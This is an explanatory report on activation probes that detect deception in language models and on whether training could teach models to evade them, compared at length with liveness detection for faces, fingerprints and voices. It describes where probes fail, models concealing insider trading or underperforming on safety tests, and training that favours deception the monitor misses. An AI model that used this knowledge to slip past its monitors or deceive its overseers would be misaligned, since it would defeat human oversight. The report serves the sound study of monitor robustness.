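# Can Trained Models Learn to Evade Monitors That Read Their Activations?

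## What an activation monitor reads and how its errors are counted

An activation monitor reads the numbers a neural network computes while processing text, and raises a flag when they suggest unwanted behaviour such as deception, misuse or cheating. Most of the research concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini. Google already runs such monitors on public versions of Gemini. Text can mislead its reader, and researchers hope the computation behind it is harder to disguise.

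Engineers fit a monitor to a model at one point in time, but developers then train the model further, sometimes using the monitor's outputs in that training. Whether a monitor still works afterwards was largely conjecture until a series of experiments in 2025 and 2026. Designers of fingerprint scanners, face recognition and lie detectors have faced a similar problem for much longer, because some of the people these systems measure alter the signal.

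### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta). The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates it using the lists for earlier tokens as well. After the last layer, the model turns the result into probabilities for the next token. The lists produced along the way are called activations. Each one is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

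Much of what a model's layers compute does not appear in its output. A model instructed to give a false answer may well have computed the true one, and a reader who sees only the answer cannot tell whether it is a lie or a mistake. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into ordinary sentences. When Anthropic applied it to Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the translations suggested that the model sometimes treated its situation as a test without mentioning this in its text.

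*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) formally states a limit to this advantage. Activations are a fixed function of the text the model has read, so an ideal observer with the same text and unlimited computing power could do at least as well without them. Activations help in practice because the model has already processed the text into a form that a very simple classifier can use.

That classifier is called a probe, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to make one. Engineers collect texts and label each as bad (1) or harmless (0). They run every text through the model and save the activations from a single layer, generally one near the middle. Then they fit the probe's weights so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, without changing the model. In use, the probe adds almost no computation,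 because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

The simplest common design is a linear probe averaged over tokens. Write x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for the activations of a text's n tokens, w for the probe's list of weights and b for a constant. The probe computes

p = σ( (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n + b )

and the monitor flags the text if p is above a threshold τ. Here w·x means multiplying each entry of x by the matching entry of w and adding up the products, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

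Suppose that activations have only three entries, and that training has produced w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. A text has three tokens, with activations (1, 0, 2), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 2). Their scores are 3, −1 and 4, which average 2. Adding b gives 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the monitor flags the text if the threshold is 0.7 but not if it is 0.9. Because the scores are averaged, one suspicious token among many thousands would hardly change the result. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a plain averaged probe missed 99% of the attacks placed inside very long prompts.

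### Counting errors

Two rates describe a monitor's performance at a given threshold. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of bad cases it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so neither rate alone shows how well the monitor separates bad cases from harmless ones.

Researchers often prefer to report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a single figure that does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random bad case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. If two bad cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the bad case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score harmless cases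 above bad ones.

AUROC gives every pair the same weight, but an operator cares mostly about the few harmless cases with the highest scores, because those determine how high the threshold must be. Recall at a fixed false positive rate is more directly useful to the operator. It is the share of bad cases that score above a threshold set so that, say, 1% of harmless cases exceed it. A probe with a high AUROC can still have low recall at a strict threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), includes a probe for falsified statements with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the bad cases at a 2% false positive rate, but only 18.9% at 1%.

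Gao found the same gap with thresholds fixed in advance on separate data. A monitor for high-stakes requests, which combined a probe with a simple text classifier, had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of the bad cases at a threshold meant to keep false positives under 5%. That threshold was cautious. The actual false positive rate was below 1%, so a looser threshold would have caught more. In a harder case, where agents had read a planted malicious instruction, a probe had an AUROC of 0.922 over single attempts, yet at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases in which an agent obeyed. That sample is small and falls short of the minimum of 40 that Gao had set.

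Monitors need low false positive rates because harmful conversations are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, and a monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It flags 90 of the harmful conversations and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 112 is genuine. For half the flags to be genuine at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless conversation in 11,000. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they chose thresholds.

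Even a correctly measured false-alarm rate can be wrong once a monitor is in use. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set the thresholds of several monitors so that each flagged 1% of one large collection of harmless user messages. On a second collection, filtered by the same rules, the same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6%. At 3.6%, the monitor in the example above would raise about 36,000 false flags. Checking a task repeatedly also makes a false alarm more likely. If a monitor checks a harmless task n times, each time with an independent chance p of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5%, Gao calculates that this chance is 40% with ten checks and 64% with twenty.

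By Gao's formula, an engineer needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident that a threshold's false positive rate is below 5%. For a rate below 1%, the minimum is 299.

### The deception probes of 2025

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, did the most to raise hopes for activation monitors. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. Each simple factual statement in the training data appeared twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers inserted these statements as the model's replies. They then removed the last five tokens of each, so that "The blue whale is the…" broke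 off before it became true or false, and fitted a logistic regression (a linear probe of the kind above) to tell which instruction had come first. Because the words of the reply were identical in both versions, the probe had to rely on traces that the instruction had left in the activations.

Although its training set was crude, the probe also worked in quite different scenarios, including one where a model conceals insider trading and one where a model deliberately underperforms on a safety test. Natarajan and colleagues report that the original AUROC values were above 0.96. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) gives the reported recall as 95–99% at a 1% false positive rate.

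The recall figure has not held up well. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, rebuilt the probe in *Did you lie?* and could match the published result only by copying what looks like an error in the released code. The written method averages each reply's score over its tokens and sets the threshold at the score that 1% of ordinary replies exceed. The code instead set the threshold from individual token scores, pooled across all the replies. Correcting this lowered recall from 96% to 73.2% on one of the original test sets, a collection of role-play scenarios. A probe that catches nearly three quarters of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of ordinary ones would still be useful, but a seemingly minor choice in setting the threshold had changed the measured recall by more than twenty points.

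Transfer to new material has also proved less dependable. Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, and got an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten deception datasets. On one of them, where models under pressure contradict facts they know, it was 0.374, worse than guessing. Yet probes trained on the test datasets reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) reports the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where probes trained on the target data scored 0.87 to 0.95 and a probe trained on role-play scored 0.61 to 0.87 when applied to that data. So the activations contain the information needed to detect deception, but a probe trained on other data reads them along the wrong direction. Part of the drop may come from using small models. When Cooney and colleagues trained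 a separate probe for each of 31 open models and asked the models to lie, detection improved with the models' general capability.

Such a probe may detect which instruction the model received rather than whether it lied, because its training label records the instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often that label matches actual lying. If the model lies at a rate h under the honest instruction and d under the deceptive one, and the two are equally common, label and behaviour agree in a share ½[(1 − h) + d] of cases. For a model that lies 10% of the time when told to be honest and 70% of the time when told to deceive, they agree in 80% of cases, so a probe could fit the training labels perfectly and still misjudge one reply in five.

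von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested for such confusions directly. They asked models to play characters such as a flat-earther, and compared the characters' false answers with true answers from the ordinary assistant. The Goldowsky-Dill probe separated these with an AUROC of 0.862. But the two kinds of answer had come with different instructions, and when the researchers placed both after the same character instruction, the figure fell to 0.438. Another of their tests asked for a sum with the answer in square brackets, and offered a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. Most of the eight earlier probes they examined, this one included, scored the wrong but obedient answer as the more truthful. Those probes had learned, to a considerable extent, to detect disobedience. *Position* (2026), a critique of the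 evidence behind claims about AI deception, reports a related fault: the Goldowsky-Dill probes often fire on harmless sarcasm, on an actor's recital of a deceptive line, and on its translation.

Instructed lies are also easier to detect than other deception. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), using a different lie detector, reports AUROC values of 0.90 to 1.00 for prompted deception and 0.53 to 0.72 for unprompted deception. Cooney and colleagues trained models to hide a fact or a habit and deny it when asked. On these models, the Goldowsky-Dill probe, refitted to each one, had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52, compared with 0.85 for prompted lies. Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and the share of honest cases the probe does not flag, and chance is 0.50.

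Better training data partly fixes this. Von Klinski and colleagues added examples in which the obedient answer is false, and their probe reached 0.976 on the character test that the older probe had failed. *SynthDeception* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that probes trained on a much larger deception dataset can outperform strong monitors that see only a model's actions. Both results are for models that had not been trained against the probes.

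### How training acts on a model

Training changes a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good replies and adjust the weights to make each token of those replies more probable. The model learns only by imitating these replies and writes none of its own during this training.

Preference learning starts with a person or a program picking the better of two replies to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a common assumption, is that each reply has a hidden reward R and that the chance of choosing reply A over reply B is e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)). If the rewards are 2 and 1, A is chosen about 73% of the time. Developers can train a second network, a reward model, to estimate these rewards from many comparisons. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips that step and adjusts the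 language model so that the chosen replies become more probable relative to the rejected ones.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a reward model or an automatic test scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, generates a group of replies to each prompt and compares each reply's score with the rest of its group. Because the model tries replies that no person wrote, it can find solutions that its developers did not foresee. Some of these are loopholes, such as code that passes the tests without doing the task. Earning a high reward through a loophole is called reward hacking.

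Developers usually restrain reinforcement learning with KL regularisation, a penalty for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, which is often the same model before this stage of training. Cundy and Gleave write the quantity to maximise as R − β·KL, where R is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. To calculate the KL divergence, divide each reply's probability under the trained model by its probability under the reference model, take the logarithm, and average the results over the trained model's replies. If the reference model gives two replies 50% each and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9·ln(1.8) + 0.1·ln(0.2), or about 0.37. The penalty doesn't directly limit activations, and two networks can produce nearly the same output probabilities from different internal states.

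A probe finds a correlate of behaviour, a pattern in the activations that accompanied the label for one set of weights and one range of texts. Training changes the weights, and the pattern and the behaviour need not change together. When developers also reward a model for avoiding flags, they add a reason for the two to separate. Cundy and Gleave cite Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". A falling number of flags could mean that the model has stopped deceiving, that it still deceives but with different activations, or that it deceives in a form the probe never recognised. The count of flags would be the same in each case, so experiments are needed to determine which outcome a given kind of training produces.

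## How biometric systems detect fake signals, and where detection fails

Biometric systems recognise people by a bodily trait such as a face, fingerprint or voice. Their software compares the sensor's reading with a stored sample, and a good photograph of the right face can closely match that sample. Showing a sensor a fake or altered trait is called a presentation attack. To detect these attacks, designers add a second classifier that checks whether the trait is genuine. This check is called presentation attack detection.

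Such a classifier is much like a probe. Developers fit it to labelled examples, then use it on cases that may differ from them. But open competitions have tested these detectors since 2009, and government laboratories test them too, so the field has repeatedly measured how much accuracy a detector loses on deceptions absent from its training. Research on activation monitors has only begun to measure this loss.

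### From sensor to decision

An ordinary phone camera records a colour image or a short video, and specialised sensors can add depth, infrared light or heat. Software then searches the recording for a liveness cue, something that a living person produces and a fake usually does not. *A Survey on Anti-Spoofing Methods for Face Recognition with RGB Cameras* (Ming, Visani and colleagues, 2020) reviews more than fifty methods for detecting fake faces and sorts them mainly by cue.

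Face recognition systems often detect fakes by texture, because paper, screens and cheap masks have a fine surface pattern unlike that of skin. They can also check depth, since a printed or displayed face is flat. Each heartbeat changes the colour of facial skin very slightly, and a video can capture the rhythm. Other methods measure reflected light. Screens look almost uniformly dark in near-infrared light, and some phone systems flash a light and check how the face reflects it. Active systems issue a challenge, such as asking the user to blink or turn their head, and check the response, while passive systems only analyse a recording.

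Each of these cues misses some attacks. Ming and colleagues report that depth methods generally miss three-dimensional masks. Pulse methods can catch masks but can miss a high-quality video, because it reproduces the changing skin colour of the person it shows. The survey found no agreed method that handles every type of attack.

A classifier next turns the cues into a score. In older systems, engineers chose the measurements by hand and fitted a simple classifier to them, while newer systems mostly use neural networks that learn their own features from labelled images. The system compares the score with a threshold and admits the user only if the trait passes this check and matches the stored sample. Designers must also decide what happens when the software cannot process an image. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) counts such failures as detected attacks in its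 tests, so a failure on a genuine user's image counts as a false alarm.

### Why each type of attack has its own error rate

The international standard for these tests, ISO/IEC 30107-3, defines two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks of one type that the detector accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it rejects as attacks. In the terms used for activation monitors, BPCER is the false positive rate, and APCER is one minus recall, worked out for a single type of attack. If higher scores are more suspicious and T is the threshold, then

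APCER(T) = (attacks of this type that score below T) / (all attacks of this type)

BPCER(T) = (genuine presentations that score T or more) / (all genuine presentations)

Suppose a laboratory tests a face detector with 1,000 genuine presentations, 900 photographs and 100 masks. The detector rejects 20 of the genuine presentations and accepts 9 photographs and 40 masks. Its BPCER is 2%, and its APCER is 1% for photographs and 40% for masks. Pooling the attacks gives 49 misses in 1,000, or 4.9%, which is far from the rate for either type. If the laboratory had used 100 photographs and 900 masks, the same detector would have missed 36.1%. A pooled rate therefore depends on the laboratory's mix of attacks, and real attackers may use a different mix.

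Khodabakhsh and Akhtar (2021), in *Unknown Presentation Attack Detection Against Rational Attackers*, turn this point into a small model. The attacker's expected payoff from attack type i is

u_i = r(1 − p_i) − c_f·p_i − c_i

where r is the reward for success, p_i the chance of detection, c_f the cost of getting caught and c_i the cost of preparing the attack. Let r be 100 and c_f be 50. An attack that costs 1 and that the detector catches 98% of the time has a payoff of 2 − 49 − 1 = −48. One that costs 10 and has a detection rate of 50% has a payoff of 50 − 25 − 10 = 15. Attackers who have learned these rates, by trial and error or from one another, will choose the second. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar conclude that a designer should raise the lowest detection rate instead of the average. For attacks that nobody has seen yet, they suggest leaving each known type out of training in turn, and taking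 the lowest detection rate on an omitted type as a rough estimate.

The model assumes that attackers know the detection rates and can carry out the better attack, so it overstates the risk from casual fraud. It fits a monitor used in training fairly well. A language model does not calculate payoffs, but if reinforcement learning penalises it for being flagged, training favours deception that the monitor misses over deception that it catches. Average recall across many kinds of deception could hide poor recall on the one kind that training goes on to favour.

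Testers of biometric systems, like testers of activation monitors, usually fix one error rate and report the other. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), which reports a large NIST test, gives APCER at a BPCER of 1% for uses such as automated border gates, where most people are honest and delays are a serious problem. For uses such as access to bank accounts, it gives BPCER at an APCER of 1%.

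### Faces, fingers and voices that detectors had not met

Fake-face detectors do best on data that resembles their training data. *Generalized Presentation Attack Detection* (Costa-Pazo, Jiménez-Cabello and colleagues, 2019) pooled ten public collections of face videos and tested two established detectors on them. The better one, which classified colour and texture, had an average error of 6.33% when trained and tested on separate parts of the pool. This average weights missed attacks and rejected genuine faces equally, so guessing would give 50%. When the detector was trained on nine collections and tested on the tenth, for each collection in turn, its error ranged from 0 to 40% and exceeded 15% for seven of the ten. The two collections with no errors contained only rigid masks, which were easy for this detector.

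The colour detector missed most fakes in two tests while rarely rejecting genuine users. On a collection recorded with smartphones, its error rate was only 3.3% on genuine samples (BPCER) but 72% on fakes (APCER). Training it on good recordings with easier fakes and testing it on poor recordings with harder ones gave rates of 4.6% and 86%. An operator who relied only on complaints from genuine users would not have noticed the problem. These detectors used hand-chosen features. Neural networks have since improved on them, but tests of newer systems show the same kind of gap between the two error rates.

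Fingerprint research has the longest public record, thanks to LivDet, a competition held every two years. Its first three editions used much the same fake materials. *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series* (Micheletto, Orrù and colleagues, 2022) suggests that entrants may have tuned their detectors to recognise those materials. The organisers therefore added unfamiliar materials to the test in 2015, and from 2017 they kept the training and test materials separate. Error rates still fell noticeably over the series, so detectors improved on fakes they had not trained on.

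A new scanner can impair fake detection as much as a new material can. For the 2023 edition of the LivDet fingerprint competition, entrants received genuine and fake images from two named scanners, but only genuine images from two others, whose make the organisers kept secret. All the test fakes were made of materials absent from the training set. *LivDet2023* (Micheletto, Casula and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 17 algorithms missed an average of 14.91% of the attacks on the named scanners and 39.58% of those on the secret ones. The design does not separate the effect of the unfamiliar scanner from that of having no fake examples for it. Overall accuracy, which included matching each finger to its owner, fell only from about 88% to 84%, so that figure alone greatly understates the problem.

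The organisers of the 2025 competition supplied no training data, so entrants had to find their own. *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2025) reports three entries for ordinary contact scanners, which missed 16.4%, 27.3% and 96.2% of attacks. The 96.2% probably reflects how that entry set its scores more than what it could detect, because in another part of the competition the same developer's software missed only 1–3% of conventional fakes. It still missed 40–58% of those made by a newer technique. The entry that missed 27.3% overall had a similar weakness, missing about 7% of conventional fakes and 46–49% of the newer kind. The entry that missed the fewest attacks had a combined system that rejected 99.7% of genuine users, which no operator would tolerate.

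The 2025 competition also covered fingerprints photographed by phone. The only entry classified at least 95% of images correctly on phones included in its training data, but only 56% on a phone model that was not. On that phone, it still caught nearly every fake but rejected 93% of genuine fingers. An unfamiliar sensor can therefore increase either kind of error, and it is hard to predict which one from results on familiar sensors.

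New speech generators appear steadily, so voice detectors must catch fakes from generators they were not trained on. ASVspoof 5, a 2024 competition in detecting synthetic and converted speech, used different generators for its training and evaluation data. The better of the organisers' two baseline detectors had an equal error rate of about 29%, meaning it missed 29% of attacks at the threshold where it also rejected 29% of genuine speech. In the part of the competition that allowed outside data and large pretrained speech models, the best entry had an equal error rate below 3%. So broad pretraining can help a great deal, although some of the gain may have come from outside data that resembled the test attacks.

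### What government tests found

Developers choose the data on which they report their own results, so independent tests are stronger evidence. In a NIST test, Ngan and colleagues ran 82 passive face algorithms from 45 developers, all working from images alone, on about 20,000 attacks of nine types and 21,000 genuine images. To discourage developers from tuning to particular attacks, NIST did not disclose the types beforehand, and it has since named only those that several developers detected well. All nine types had already appeared in public literature, so the test measured how broadly the algorithms covered known attacks more than how well they would handle entirely new ones.

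Some algorithms were nearly perfect on one type of attack and poor on another. At a BPCER of 1%, one algorithm missed none of the photographs and screens and 1% of the flexible silicone masks, but it missed 52% and 56% of the attacks of two undisclosed types. Results also differed between NIST's separate tests for impersonation and for concealment, in which a person only wants to avoid recognition. On the same images of one undisclosed type, the best algorithm in the impersonation test missed 13% and the best in the concealment test missed 62%. Fewer algorithms took part in the concealment test (27, compared with 82), which may explain some of the gap.

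Ngan and colleagues also found signs that detectors had learned the wrong cue. Many test images showed the frame of the photograph or tablet and the hand holding it. When the testers zoomed in to remove the frame and hand, most leading algorithms missed more attacks. In the concealment test, one algorithm's miss rate rose from 0.9% to 7% and another's from 8% to 31%. The fake face was the same, so these algorithms had relied partly on its surroundings. The deception probes that learned to recognise an instruction instead of a lie had a similar fault. A test in which every example had the same surroundings would not have exposed this kind of fault.

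The US Department of Homeland Security tests commercial systems under conditions closer to real use. Its 2025 rally for systems that check identity remotely covered 12 passive and six active face systems, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Eight of the passive systems met the target for rejecting few genuine users, but only one met the target for catching attacks, with an APCER of 1.7% and a BPCER below 0.5%. One would expect this imbalance from the 2019 face research. Good results are easier to achieve and to check with genuine users than with attackers.

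Lighting and the way the picture is taken also affect how often these products make errors, even when the attacker is no more skilled. Vemury and colleagues (2026) used a statistical model of test results to estimate that commercial detectors make about four times as many errors in low light. The odds of an error doubled when the software took the picture automatically instead of leaving it to the user.

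### Training on more attacks and more settings

A developer whose detector misses masks can add examples of masks to the training data. This usually works for masks of that kind, but has less encouraging results on other attacks. Costa-Pazo and colleagues trained on nine collections and still saw errors of up to 40% on the tenth. In the 2023 fingerprint competition, the one entry that used extra training data detected attacks less accurately overall than the same team's entry without it. More examples also cost money, because skilled staff have to make the fakes and record them on each new sensor.

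Domain generalisation is a way to get more from the examples a developer already has. A domain is a collection of images with its own cameras, lighting, people and fakes. The developer trains the detector on several domains together and discourages it from using features that differ between them. In a common version, the developer also trains a second classifier to identify an image's domain from the detector's features, and trains the detector to make that classifier fail. The features that still separate genuine faces from fakes should then work across cameras and rooms.

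Long, Zhang and Shan (2024), in *Generalized Face Liveness Detection via De-fake Face Generator*, say this approach has brought large improvements on unseen collections but is still limited by the attack types in the training data. A feature that is stable across collections may be useless against masks if none of the collections contains them. A related method, domain adaptation, also uses unlabelled data from the place where the detector will work. This suits a developer who knows the setting in advance, though it can reduce accuracy elsewhere. González-Soler, Gomez-Barrero and Busch (2021), in *On the Generalisation Capabilities of Fisher Vector based Face Presentation Attack Detection*, describe one such method and consider its equal error rates on known attacks poor, at between 3.2% and 7.2% on three collections. These techniques are therefore better suited to new cameras and lighting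 than to new kinds of fake.

### Learning only what is genuine

Anomaly detection, or one-class classification, does not require a complete list of attacks. The developer trains a detector on genuine samples alone to estimate the region of feature space where they lie, and the detector flags anything too far outside it. In principle, it could catch a fake that nobody had imagined, provided the fake differs from genuine samples in the features the detector measures.

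In the studies that González-Soler and colleagues review, one-class models have brought modest and uneven gains. In experiments by Nikisins and colleagues, a one-class model beat two-class classifiers on some attack types but not on others. A harder test left each of 13 attack types out of training in turn. A network that grouped known attacks into families had an average equal error rate of 16% on this test, and a method by George and Marcel that included a one-class model reached 12%. At 12%, a system would reject nearly one in eight genuine users and admit the same share of attackers.

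A genuine face in unusual light, or a genuine finger on a new scanner, may also lie far from the training samples, so a detector that treats novelty as a sign of fakery can reject it. Long and colleagues found that adding many genuine faces to the training data could make existing detectors worse, probably because those faces differed from the genuine faces in the test data. Their method instead uses the extra faces to train a generator, which learns only from genuine faces and produces a "real" version of each input. The detector then examines where the input differs from that version. They report better results than earlier methods on unseen settings and unseen attacks, but the final classifier still trains on labelled fakes, so this is not purely a one-class method.

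A high AUROC can make these detectors look better than they are, as it can with probes. González-Soler and colleagues' method, which models groups of similar features among known samples, reached an AUROC above 0.98 on unknown attacks. But to hold missed attacks to 1%, it had to reject up to 17% of genuine users.

### Extra sensors

Adding a sensor gives the detector a signal that a colour image doesn't contain. A thermal camera can check the pattern of heat on a living face, and a depth sensor can expose a flat picture. Kong, Wang and Li (2022), in *Digital and Physical Face Attacks*, describe systems that use a phone's own hardware. One emits sound and analyses the echo from the face, and it has reached an accuracy above 96% with sound alone. Another checks that the head movement in a video agrees with the phone's motion sensors. A third compares the pulse measured from videos of the face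 and a fingertip, which should agree in a living person.

These methods work well on the attacks for which their designers chose the sensor, but the evidence is weaker for other attacks. González-Soler and colleagues say that accuracy falls drastically on unknown attacks, because each sensor suits particular kinds of fake, and that a thermal sensor for a phone can cost more than €250. Kong and colleagues note that a mask defeated Apple's Face ID in 2017, although that system measures depth. A mask also has depth, so measuring depth may not expose it. An extra signal helps against unseen attacks only if those attacks fail to reproduce it, and the designer has to judge this before seeing them.

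### Combining detectors

Fusion combines the scores of several detectors. Ngan and colleagues tried the simplest form on the NIST data, adding the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms for each image. The table shows the share of concealment attacks missed at a BPCER of 1%. Some attack types are listed only by number because NIST has not disclosed them.

| Type of attack | Best single algorithm | Four algorithms combined |
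|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 13% | 6.2% |
| Type 2 | 12% | 1% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 5% | 1% |
| Type 4 | 62% | 26% |
| Type 5 | 0% | 4% |
| Protective face mask | 0% | 0% |
| Type 7 | 14% | 1.7% |
| Photograph or screen | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Photograph or screen, zoomed in | 6% | 15% |
| Type 9 | 5.2% | 0.3% |

The comparison favours the single algorithms, because the middle column takes the best one for each row and no operator could know beforehand which that would be. The combination still did better in seven of the ten rows and tied in one. On Type 5, one of the four algorithms missed nothing while each of the others missed at least a third, and adding scores can let three wrong answers outweigh a right one. On the zoomed photographs and screens, two of the four did fairly well alone, missing 7% and 12%, but the other two missed more than 80%. The comparison also favours the combination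 in one way, because NIST chose the four from the leaders in this same test, so the gain might be smaller on new attacks. Combining algorithms still has the clearest evidence of any remedy here, and it works because different developers' algorithms make different mistakes. Ensembles of probes also need their members to make different mistakes, which is harder to achieve when all the probes read the same activations.

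A system can also combine several traits, such as a face and a fingerprint, but how much this helps depends on how it combines them. If the system adds the two scores, a very convincing fake of one trait can make up for a weak score on the other. If it requires each trait to pass separately, an attacker must defeat both checks, but the system also rejects more genuine users. If each check independently rejects 2% of genuine users, about 4% would fail at least one.

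### Asking for a response

Challenge-response changes the attacker's task more than a passive check does, because the attacker must respond to an unpredictable request, such as turning their head. A photograph cannot show the movement, and an ordinary recording contains the right response only if its maker foresaw the request. Ming and colleagues list these methods as effective against photographs and replayed video, but not against sophisticated deepfakes, which can imitate a response. The protection weakens as software gets better at producing a suitable response in time.

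In the 2025 rally, three of the six active systems met the target for catching attacks, compared with one of the 12 passive systems. One active system stopped every attack but wrongly flagged 6% of genuine attempts as attacks (its BPCER). The sample is small, though, and the best passive system did better than several active ones. Active checks take longer. An Idemia system that met all the targets averaged 23 seconds per transaction, while the best passive system took 2.3 seconds.

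Active and passive systems are hard to compare fairly, because a stored video cannot respond to an active system's request. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that in an earlier test by the department, with 661 volunteers, testers ran active systems live and passive systems on existing samples. The two kinds may also fail on different attacks. Aware, the only company known to have entered both in the 2025 rally, says that its active system blocked all attacks in two of the test's classes and its passive system blocked all attacks in the third, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*. These results are self-reported, but they suggest a case for using both kinds.

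Most activation monitors resemble passive biometric systems because they score whatever the model computes. A developer could also ask a model chosen questions and read its activations as it answers, which is closer to a challenge. The biometric results give some reason to expect this to help, but a language model, unlike a person asked to move their face, might have been trained to defeat the challenge.

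### Attacks that bypass the sensor

All these checks depend on the image having come from the sensor. In an injection attack, someone feeds a digital image or video directly into the software, in place of the camera's output. Ngan and colleagues are particularly concerned about personal devices, because the receiving service may be unable to tell a virtual camera from the physical one. The injected video has no paper edge, screen pattern or mask surface for a presentation attack detector to find. NIST left such attacks out of its test, so its scores don't measure how well systems detect them.

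Detectors that examine the content of digital fakes also generalise poorly. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar cite a deepfake detection challenge run by Facebook, in which the best algorithm detected only 65% of fakes from unfamiliar generators. In the 2025 fingerprint competition, one of the three detectors missed substantially more fakes for most materials when the images were digitally altered, while another remained robust. Defenders therefore also need evidence of where the data came from, such as proof that a particular physical camera recorded it and that nobody changed it on the way. That evidence has to come from device and software security, because a better liveness classifier cannot provide it.

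Activation monitors are less exposed to substituted signals than biometric systems are. The company that runs the model usually computes the activations on its own machines and passes them straight to the probe, so a user has no separate way to substitute false ones. Users can still influence activations through the text they send, and training can change how the model produces them.

Standards for injection attacks came later than those for presentation attacks. The ISO/IEC 30107 series defines an attack as something presented to the capture device, so a product can pass its tests without being tested against injected video. In 2024 CEN, the European standards body, published CEN/TS 18099, a technical specification for testing injection attack detection. Laboratories began evaluating commercial products against it, and an ISO/IEC committee started work on an international standard, ISO/IEC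 25456. A common test will make products easier to compare, but its maintainers will have to keep adding attacks, as the organisers of the fingerprint competition did when they switched to testing detectors on unfamiliar materials.

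## People who alter their own signal: changed fingerprints and resisted lie detectors

Most presentation attacks come from impostors, who want a system to take them for someone else, but some come from concealers, who want it not to recognise them. Yoon, Feng and Jain (2012) draw this distinction in *Altered Fingerprints*. People typically use fake fingers to adopt another identity, whereas they alter their fingers to mask their own identity.

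A concealer facing a watch list has an easier task in one respect than an impostor, who must resemble a particular person closely enough to pass a threshold. The concealer only has to stay below a match threshold, because the system lets through anyone who doesn't match the list. An activation monitor works in much the same way, flagging activations that resemble the bad examples in its training data and passing the rest. A model that went on deceiving while its activations changed would therefore be closer to a concealer than to an impostor, since its activations would only have to score below the threshold, not match those of a particular honest reply.

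### Detecting the alteration itself

Yoon and colleagues studied 4,433 altered fingerprints that a law enforcement agency had collected from 270 people. Some of these people had been arrested more than once, which gave the researchers 1,335 pairs of prints from the same finger before and after alteration. They ran the pairs through a commercial matcher, with the threshold set high enough that no two different fingers in a standard collection matched. The matcher failed to match 83% of the pairs. It matched the other 17% because enough of the original pattern had survived.

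The researchers then built a detector that looks for signs of alteration and does not need an earlier print. One sign is a break in the flow of the ridges. On a natural finger, ridges change direction smoothly except at a few points, such as the centre of a whorl. The software measures the ridge direction θ across the print, fits a smooth surface to these measurements, and compares each one with the fitted direction θ̂:

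ε = min(|θ − θ̂|, 180° − |θ − θ̂|) / 90°

A ridge at 180° has the same direction as one at 0°, so directions of 170° and 10° differ by only 20°, and ε is 0.22. On natural prints, ε is large only near the few special points, but on many altered prints it is also large along scars. The other sign of alteration is the distribution of minutiae, the places where ridges end or fork. Minutiae are spread fairly evenly over a natural print, whereas damaged skin often produces dense clusters of false ones. Yoon and colleagues trained a classifier on both signs.

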